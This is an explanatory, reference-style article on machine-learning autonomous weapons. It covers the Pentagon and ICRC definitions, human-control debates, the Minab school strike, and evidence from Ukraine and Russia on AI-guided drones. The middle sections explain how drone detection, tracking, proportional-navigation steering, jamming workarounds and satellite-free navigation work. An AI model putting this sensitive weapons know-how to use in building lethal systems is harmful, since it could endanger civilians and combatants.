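# Machine-learning autonomous weapons and arms races between major militaries

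## What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple kinds, such as naval mines, are old. Machine learning, which builds software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, has enabled such weapons to recognise more kinds of things and operate in more places. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military systems with uncrewed or AI-centred capabilities from the United States, China, Russia and six other countries. Some are still in development and others have already been used in combat.

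Militaries want these weapons because machines react faster than people and can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to a pilot. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command gave another reason in 2005, that the machines do not get hungry or frightened or forget their orders (reprinted in *Warfare*, 2026, a reference entry on the subject). Critics fear wrongful killings for which nobody is held responsible. Another fear is that governments will rush the weapons into service because their rivals are doing so, and that fast machines on both sides could then start or widen a war that no government chose. Since 2014 states have discussed limits under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus.

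### Two definitions

The Pentagon set out an early official definition in Directive 3000.09, dated 21 November 2012 (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the 2012 text had "human operator" and the Pentagon dropped "human", but this changed little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

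The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, uses almost the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", where engaging a target means applying force to it. Neither definition requires a weapon to use artificial intelligence.

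The ICRC goes on to explain how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The Pentagon instead contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, a type of weapon that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" chosen by an operator. Its directive excludes mines, cyber tools and unguided munitions, among other classes. The Pentagon sorts weapons to decide which ones need approval from senior officials, while the ICRC is arguing for new international law.

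The American wording may change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks to American troops. No replacement text was public by early December.

### Loops and human control

Military writers also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only when a person has chosen the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks unsupervised, or too fast for a supervisor to stop it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches these labels to the Pentagon's categories: semi-autonomous,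 operator-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

The labels are convenient but unreliable. *Warfare* uses "on the loop" for a self-aiming rifle that picks the moment to fire at a target its user has chosen. Under the directive, that rifle is semi-autonomous because the operator still chooses the target, so on Tan's scheme the human is in the loop. The Phalanx, a US Navy gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is also classified in two ways. *Warfare* puts it out of the loop because no sailor can keep pace with it, while the Pentagon counts weapons of this kind as operator-supervised because an operator can halt them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that some drones can switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attack as the mission requires, in which case a single label per weapon makes little sense.

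American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase never appears in the 2012 directive, and the Pentagon did not add it in 2023. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official described the directive as keeping a human in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet by deciding carefully where and when to switch a weapon on.

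Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Its meaning is disputed, but the core is that people must understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and be able to stop it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out a demanding version, in which the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate, the machine may have to run at human speed, and human decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. It draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that divided the means of control into limits on the weapon (such as its types of target), limits on the environment, and human supervision.

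Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that neither standard includes a way to measure it. Supporters of meaningful control have not specified what counts as "meaningful" when events move fast, and the Pentagon has not specified how much judgment is "appropriate". The objection is fair, because a test engineer could not use either phrase to determine whether a ten-second chance to veto an attack is enough.

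### Five weapons

A naval mine explodes when its sensors register the noise, magnetism or pressure of a passing hull. The ICRC considers it an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. It also fits the directive's wording, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report critics' objection that the American definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. But a separate clause excludes mines from the directive. The disagreement over mines is therefore about scope and has little to do with the definitions.

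A ship's close-in defence gun such as the Phalanx tracks incoming missiles by radar and can open fire without an order. Both definitions cover it, even though a sailor can shut it off. It is the sort of autonomous weapon that worries people least, and the Pentagon exempts it from senior review when it defends a crewed ship. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use their current autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene.

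The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a single-use armed drone that waits over an area and then dives into a target. Its crew chooses the area, and the drone homes in on a radar transmitting there without anyone having chosen that particular radar. The Harpy is therefore autonomous on both definitions, although it uses no machine learning.

In terminal guidance, software steers a weapon through the last stretch of flight after a person has chosen the target. For example, a drone pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and onboard software steers the drone into it. The Pentagon classes such a drone as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC likewise does not count "locking on" to a target that someone has defined beforehand as autonomous. If smoke hides the vehicle and the software picks up a bus instead, the drone hits something that no person chose. Under the Pentagon's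 definition, this is an unintended engagement by a weapon that is still semi-autonomous, because the test is what the weapon "is intended" to engage.

The directive counts missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it turns on. The same missile could therefore be classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. Some of these missiles look rather like autonomous weapons under the ICRC's description, which refers to sensors and target profiles.

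The last drone searches several square kilometres for any tank and attacks the first one it recognises. It is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even though a person decided that it should attack enemy tanks. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a class of target or even one model of tank. The drone is also autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because "tank" here is a target profile. Both definitions put it in the same category as the Harpy, although recognising a tank among tractors and wrecks is much harder than finding a radar by its transmissions.

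### When a person gives the order

A decision-support system is software that finds or ranks targets, or proposes actions, for a human who gives the order. The ICRC's definition excludes such systems, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. The best-known example is Maven, a platform from the company Palantir that American commanders use to assemble intelligence and pick targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Humans ordered these strikes, which were part of the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

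A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had to approve them all in sequence, approval would be a formality. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each target, and staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war began. So one cannot conclude from the rate alone that nobody reviewed the targets. Approval is a real check if the person giving it has time, has some information that did not come through the same software, and can refuse without trouble. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who may overrule the machine.

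On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 dead and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 of the dead were children. Officials from an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

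凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state-television summary of the American reporting, gives the fullest account of the sequence. American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent entries in the target files.

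AI's role remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' summary. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which may well be true and is compatible with everything above. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. For now, accounts of the causes rely on what officials have told reporters.

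If those officials are right, more time to approve the strike would not have saved the school, because an officer with half an hour and the same file would have read the same wrong label. The 2019 note or a fresh look at the images could have helped.

A popular compromise is for machines to inform people and for people to decide. Ramos (2026) defends it in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos gave the order to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the inputs and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but still wants a human to make the decision. At Minab, some of the staff seem to have assumed they had such software, and people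 who believe a machine has already checked the data may check it less themselves.

The Minab strike did not involve an autonomous weapon by either definition, because people ordered an attack on a place and missiles flew to it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) nonetheless reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The term "semi-autonomous" is loose here, but the developer has a point, because much of what people fear from autonomous weapons can happen while a human gives every order.

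### Whether machine learning needs its own category

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to redraw the boundary. In their scheme a military system needs extra oversight when it meets two criteria:

1. Machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, are necessary for the system to function, and they bring risks particular to such methods: misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment, or getting worse in surroundings unlike the training data.
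2. At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

Machine-learning weapons belong in a separate category because older automatic weapons are limited in ways that engineers can understand. A Harpy follows a simple rule about radar signals, so an engineer can work out beforehand what will set it off. A neural network that recognises tanks has no such rule to inspect. Its behaviour comes from millions of fitted numbers, and it may fail over a change that no human would notice or care about. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

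The criteria classify the cases differently from the two official definitions. They exclude mines, the Harpy and a radar-guided gun with hand-written rules, still include the tank-hunting drone, and add Maven. The drone that locks on to its pilot's choice is a borderline case even if its tracker is a neural network, since it is debatable whether following a target contributes to a decision about force. The category's name, "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", is awkward because the category includes advisory software that is neither autonomous nor a weapon. It is clearer to keep "autonomous weapon" for a machine that selects and attacks targets, and to call software like Maven a "decision-support system".

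A serious objection to defining these weapons by their use of machine learning is that definitions should depend on what a weapon does to people, not on the technique inside it. The ICRC stresses that the laws of war are neutral about technology. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines, which involved no software, because the mines could not tell a soldier from a child. A definition based on neural networks would also become outdated, and it could burden a learned system that makes fewer mistakes than the hand-written one it replaces. The ICRC's proposal follows this logic and would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, however they work inside. The ICRC treats machine learning as an aggravating factor, particularly where a weapon's functioning can change after the attack has begun.

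The objection seems right for deciding which weapons to forbid, but it is weaker as a guide to what to inspect. Nobody can observe a weapon's effects before it is used, so reviewers need an earlier sign of which tests each system requires. The presence of a learned model is a good sign that they should try the weapon in unfamiliar terrain and test it again after each update, which would be largely wasted effort on a contact mine. The first criterion requires specific risks as well as a technique, so the two sides are closer than their slogans make them seem.

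### How the worry arose

In April 2013, five months after the first Pentagon directive, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London and called for a pre-emptive ban. According to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons*, the movement asked states that year to consider fully what the weapons could mean for people in war, and the parties to the CCW agreed to take up the subject. The concerns at this stage were mainly humanitarian and legal questions about whether a machine could tell civilians from fighters and who would answer for its mistakes.

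The arms race became prominent in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter used the familiar definition, which included small drones that search for and kill people who fit set criteria, but excluded cruise missiles for which humans make all the targeting decisions. That exclusion would cover the Tomahawks at Minab.

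The signatories argued that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. They expected every significant military to be able to mass-produce them cheaply because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce raw materials. They concluded that if any major power pressed ahead, "a global arms race" was "virtually inevitable", and that the weapons would in time reach black markets, terrorists and dictators. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines would spare the owner's troops, but warned that this could also make it easier to go to war. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

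## How machine learning guides weapons and what it has done in battle

### From camera image to impact

Much of the machine learning in today's weapons runs on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from a nose camera. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes an add-on module for these drones with a camera and a small computer board. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes how the module works. When the pilot finds a moving truck and flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck and the board takes over the flying.

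The process starts with the camera, which delivers about 30 images a second, each a grid of numbers. This step involves no machine learning, but the optics limit how far away the software can recognise a target. With a camera 640 pixels across and a 90-degree view, a seven-metre tank one kilometre away covers about two pixels, and no software can recognise a tank from two pixels. A high-definition camera with a 30-degree view gives about 25. According to CSIS, the range at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions.

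An object detector then searches each image for possible targets. This step depends most on machine learning. People draw labeled boxes around the tanks and trucks in thousands of images, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its boxes match the human ones. The usual design, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. After training, the early filters tend to respond to edges and the later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or a turret, although nobody specified those patterns. Given a new image, the network outputs boxes, each with a label and a score. Engineers set the threshold score for a detection. Lowering it catches more real targets but also produces more false ones. Detectors also make stranger errors that changing the threshold can't fix.

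The drone's tracker then follows one truck from image to image. A simple tracker searches each new image for the patch of pixels most similar to the one inside the box, which requires no training data. The Fourth Law pairs an algorithm that follows the target's movement with a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline. Many trackers also estimate the target's speed to predict where it will reappear after it passes behind a tree. Engineers have used that kind of prediction in radar since the 1960s.

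Steering is control engineering too. The target's position in the image gives its direction from the drone. Missile designers have long used a rule called proportional navigation, which exploits the fact that two moving objects will collide if the bearing from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks. When the bearing drifts, the weapon turns to cancel the drift:

sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rate at which the bearing drifts

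N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose a drone closes on a truck at 30 metres per second while the truck's bearing changes by two degrees (0.035 radians) per second. If N is 3, the drone must accelerate sideways at about 3 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the acceleration of gravity. An ordinary flight controller converts that acceleration into motor speeds. Makers rarely publish which rule their drones follow, and some drones may simply keep their nose pointed at the target.

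Finally, the drone's warhead explodes on impact. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss its weakest spot.

The same software can guide a semi-autonomous weapon, in which the pilot picks the box, or an autonomous one, in which the software sends its highest-scoring box straight to the tracker. For a drone that already carries a detector, the difference may be a few lines of code.

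### Why jamming creates the demand

A remotely piloted drone sends video and receives commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out both signals with noise. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in the last seconds of its approach. At 30 metres per second, a drone crosses 300 metres in ten seconds. It can fly that distance without a pilot if its software locked on to the target from a kilometre away.

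Onboard guidance also helps when the enemy is not jamming. A drone can lose its signal when it descends behind a hill or a building. Video delays of two to three seconds also cause problems, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time. Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones too, as the commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces has acknowledged.

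*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025 and came home disillusioned, largely because of jamming. Axe thinks terminal guidance has since mostly solved the jamming problem. This guidance reached small FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and, in 2026, fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes far behind the front.

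Terminal guidance protects only the end of the flight, and larger jammers can cut the link before the pilot has found a target. The VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, has a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming and the pilot can see again. If the jamming also covers the target area, the pilot never gets the picture back, and only a drone that can find its own target is useful. Jamming therefore gives militaries a reason to go beyond terminal guidance even if they would rather keep a pilot involved.

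Jamming does not make onboard guidance essential, because drones have other ways around it. Some unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them and need no radio. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected fibre-optic drones to spread, and that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly with vehicles on uneven ground. Other drones switch frequencies when the enemy jams one, but this fails once the enemy can jam every available frequency. A cable limits how far a drone can fly, so onboard guidance has its clearest advantage on long flights.

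### Finding the way without satellites

Jammers also block or falsify satellite navigation signals. A drone can instead estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration, but the position error grows with the square of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes.

Cameras can correct much of this. In visual odometry, the computer measures how the ground shifts between images to work out how far the drone has moved. The American company Skydio first got this working only below 30 metres, because the ground has too few distinct features when seen from higher up, and later raised the limit to 300 metres. Small errors still add up, so long-range drones also compare the view below with stored satellite images, matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account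 in Euromaidan Press (2026). A good match gives the drone a new position and removes the accumulated error. Neural networks trained on landscapes can help with the matching, and standard estimation methods combine the result with data from the other sensors.

Ukraine's long-range drones need all this to cross a strip of Russian jamming that CSIS estimated to be 60 kilometres wide. Planners often give them routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. In early 2025, a human still did most of the steering during the final approach of the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. A weapon can thus navigate by itself for hundreds of kilometres to a target that people chose.

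### Swarms

The drones in a swarm coordinate with each other instead of waiting for separate pilots. Typically each one broadcasts its position and what it has detected, and software divides up the work. One common method is an auction in which each drone bids the time or battery charge it would need to reach each target, and the lowest bidder takes the job. If the enemy shoots that drone down, the others bid again. Simple rules about spacing prevent collisions. None of this requires machine learning, although developers can also use it to train swarm behaviour in simulation.

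A working swarm would let one person direct many drones, and it could keep operating after losing some of them. But the drones need radio links to each other, which an enemy can jam, although short links are harder to jam than long ones.

CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine by early 2025, and no swarm whose members communicated, made decisions and adapted together. News stories often call any large group of drones a swarm. For instance, the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 flew in a group of about six, but none transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza (2026), which summarised a New York Times investigation. They can therefore hardly have been coordinating by radio, and had probably just received similar instructions before launch.

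### Hit rates, numbers and cost

The best-known figures on terminal guidance come from the CSIS interviews. Terminal guidance raised the share of drones that successfully engaged a target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and reduced the number of drones units needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two claims are consistent, because a success rate of 10 to 20 percent means an average of five to ten drones per success.

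It is much more certain that terminal guidance helps than how much it helps. Nobody measured these success rates in a side-by-side trial. They are estimates from soldiers and from companies, some of which sell the modules. Interviewees may have meant different things by success, and pilots may have saved the better drones for easier conditions or more important targets. The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that the most skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, guided drones succeed perhaps twice as often, rather than four or five times as often.

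The evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and said there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the added guidance (relayed in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Better guidance also doesn't help a drone that the enemy shoots down. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, that only about a tenth of long-range drones reach their targets even when they have overwhelmed the defences.

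Guidance is cheap, with The Fourth Law's module costing $50 to $100 in early 2025. For example, if a $500 FPV drone succeeds 15 percent of the time, each success costs about $3,300 in drones. Adding a $100 module that raises the success rate to 75 percent would lower that to $800. A skilled pilot who succeeds 40 percent of the time without the module would still use $1,250 in drones per success. The module also saves on training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

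In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). It is unclear whether the military met that goal.

The firmest numbers for 2026 concern middle-strike drones. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, American-designed loitering munitions with a range of over 200 kilometres, at targets inside Russia in the three months to September. Most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source who spoke to Rozouvan (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). If the source is right, Ukraine used about as many guided drones of this one type in a summer as it had ordered of all types in 2024.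 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the ministry had contracted 300 percent more middle-strike drones in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (The Kyiv Independent, *'Hell is beginning'*, 2026).

The effect of these drones is harder to count. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean institute, cites analysts' assessment that drones of this class struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May. Dividing such a figure by the number of launches does not give a hit rate, because analysts count only the strikes for which they can find evidence.

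### Have weapons chosen their own targets?

Nearly all of this is compatible with a person choosing every target. Claims that weapons have chosen targets themselves are much rarer, and the strength of the evidence for them varies a lot.

The most famous case is the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, during the previous year's fighting in Libya, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating convoys with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it published no evidence about the mode in which the drones had operated, though many news stories presented the report as the first account of a machine deciding to kill someone. STM's chief executive responded that the drone cannot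 attack unless an operator gives the order. The Kargu-2 was probably in Libya, but how it was used there remains unknown.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues list the Kargu-2 as deployed in Libya and say it can target particular people by facial recognition. They add that at least 14 other loitering munitions have specifications suggesting they could pursue individual people. Specifications describe what a maker is offering for sale rather than how a weapon has been used, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

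New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a more explicit claim on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode". The drones cut their radio links, searched an area and attacked whatever they found. Operators who flew piloted drones over the area afterwards concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The account is specific and technically plausible, but it comes from a man who makes drones, and the deaths were inferred from a later flight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*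 (2026).

Fedorov later confirmed something similar but did not mention deaths. About two weeks after he was ousted as minister, he told Kramer (2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*) that Ukraine had carried out strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that picks its targets without a radio connection to a pilot. He said the drone was not in mass production.

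The Lancet was Russia's best-known guided drone in the earlier years of the war. It is a loitering munition with an Nvidia computer that tracks targets, and in 2023 Ukraine's commander-in-chief described it as particularly hard to defend against. Tracking alone does not make it an autonomous weapon. In their 2025 survey, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Lancet identifies its targets independently, but in the same sentence they write that it "reportedly" has autonomous targeting, so the survey does not establish how it has chosen targets in combat.

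The physical evidence is better for the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its operators had sent it to the station and that software had picked the final target, probably a propane tank. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Bondar called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

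The findings come from one side in a war, and the wreckage that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters came from two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Even so, the evidence of autonomy is fairly strong. A drone without a receiver cannot take orders from a pilot. It could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, so the list of target types is stronger evidence than the missing receiver. But the autonomy was narrow, because people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose an object there. In that respect the Molniya resembled a Harpy with a very small search area. The drone failed to get around a building and never reached its target, so the deaths are little guide to how well the software recognises propane tanks.

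Accounts also differ on how common these drones are. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large-scale use three days before the strike, while Meduza relayed a Ukrainian statement that Russia had been testing them in the area since May. Finding a chip does not settle such questions. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence found the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The module suggests that the missile can run a neural network, but it does not show what the network does.

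The Hornet may be the most important unclear case, given how many there are. Janes, the defence publisher for which Rozouvan writes, credits it with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", which would make it an autonomous weapon, but RSIS describes drones of its class as homing in semi-autonomously. The Bumblebee, a smaller drone from the same company, is similarly unclear. LB.ua (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack that a person started, or that it starts one itself.

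### Aircraft, ships and submarines

Larger machines are further behind, at least as far as is publicly known. The 2025 survey by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, based on data from 2019 to 2024, lists the American XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany piloted fighters, as still in development. Its maker has priced it at $2 million to $5 million, far less than a crewed fighter. The survey lists the Orca, a large American submarine drone, and China's JARI-USV-A patrol vessel as demonstrated, and the American Ghost Fleet of uncrewed ships as deployed. These labels refer to vehicles that operate without a crew and are not evidence that any of them has selected and attacked a target.

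In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely throughout. CSIS listed swarms and the extension of autonomy to ground, sea and undersea vehicles as the two main challenges ahead. Submarines perhaps need autonomy most, since radio barely penetrates seawater.

### Battlefield video and fast updates

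A detector's accuracy depends on the examples it is trained on, and the war in Ukraine has produced a great many. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined Ukraine's defence ministry, began labelling footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from the north and stopped driving freely on the roads, models trained on that footage became much less useful. The team moved to drone video, in which vehicles appear at different angles and sizes. It wrote common rules for labelling and built one large dataset from which developers can extract smaller ones, such as footage from a particular altitude or type of camera. It keeps a separate test set that includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Small models trained for one type of footage were more accurate than a single general model, and they also run on cheaper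 chips.

In March 2026 Fedorov announced that Ukraine's military would make millions of drone videos available to companies from Ukraine and allied countries, as *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reported. By June an American start-up, Enabled Intelligence, had added more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of drone footage from the war to its library for training military models, according to InternetUA (2026).

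This material lets developers improve weapons during a war faster than was once possible. The clearest published example is Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then it retrains the model and updates every station remotely. Visual detectors also need retraining whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys. The Australian Army Research Centre now regards the ability to quickly design, build, adapt and counter uncrewed systems as a core part of fighting power.

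Gerald Mako observes in Small Wars Journal that armed forces set rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and then maintain it for years, assuming it will stay roughly the same. But a drone that passed its review as semi-autonomous in the spring could receive a software update in the summer that lets it pick targets, with no visible change to the hardware. When thousands of drones run the same software, an update changes all of them at once and gives every one any mistake it contains.

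Rivals can copy a drone's airframe within weeks, but encrypted software takes longer to copy, and battlefield footage is hard for countries at peace to get. They have to obtain it from Ukraine or Russia, or rely on exercises and simulations. The footage will mostly show Russian and Ukrainian equipment in Ukrainian fields and towns, so it may be poor preparation for a war somewhere else.

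## How learned targeting fails and why rivals may test it too little

A detector is dependable only on images that resemble its training data. Training fits a network to a fixed set of images and does not check how the network handles others. If most of the tanks in the set stood on sand, the network may depend on the contrast between a dark hull and pale ground, which disappears in a forest. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training data and the conditions of use.

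### Unfamiliar places and weather

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven, the American targeting platform, identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested whether civilian training data can substitute for military images. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 new frames from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames showed people, cars and armoured vehicles such as T-72 tanks, sometimes in snow or half hidden by trees. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, which is much easier than telling a tank from a tractor. Even so, the best of them only approached an average precision of 30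 percent, where 100 percent means finding every object, drawing an accurate box around it and raising no false alarms.

Unfamiliarity is probably only part of the explanation. Small, half-hidden vehicles are hard for any detector to find, and nobody trained a detector on the military images for comparison. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) isolates the effect of weather better, because it compares identical computer-generated scenes with and without bad weather. Snow lowered the detectors' scores by 8.2 points under a loose standard for placing the box around a target and 12.2 under a strict one. The targets were flying drones, not vehicles, and most of the detectors' errors were missed drones rather than false alarms.

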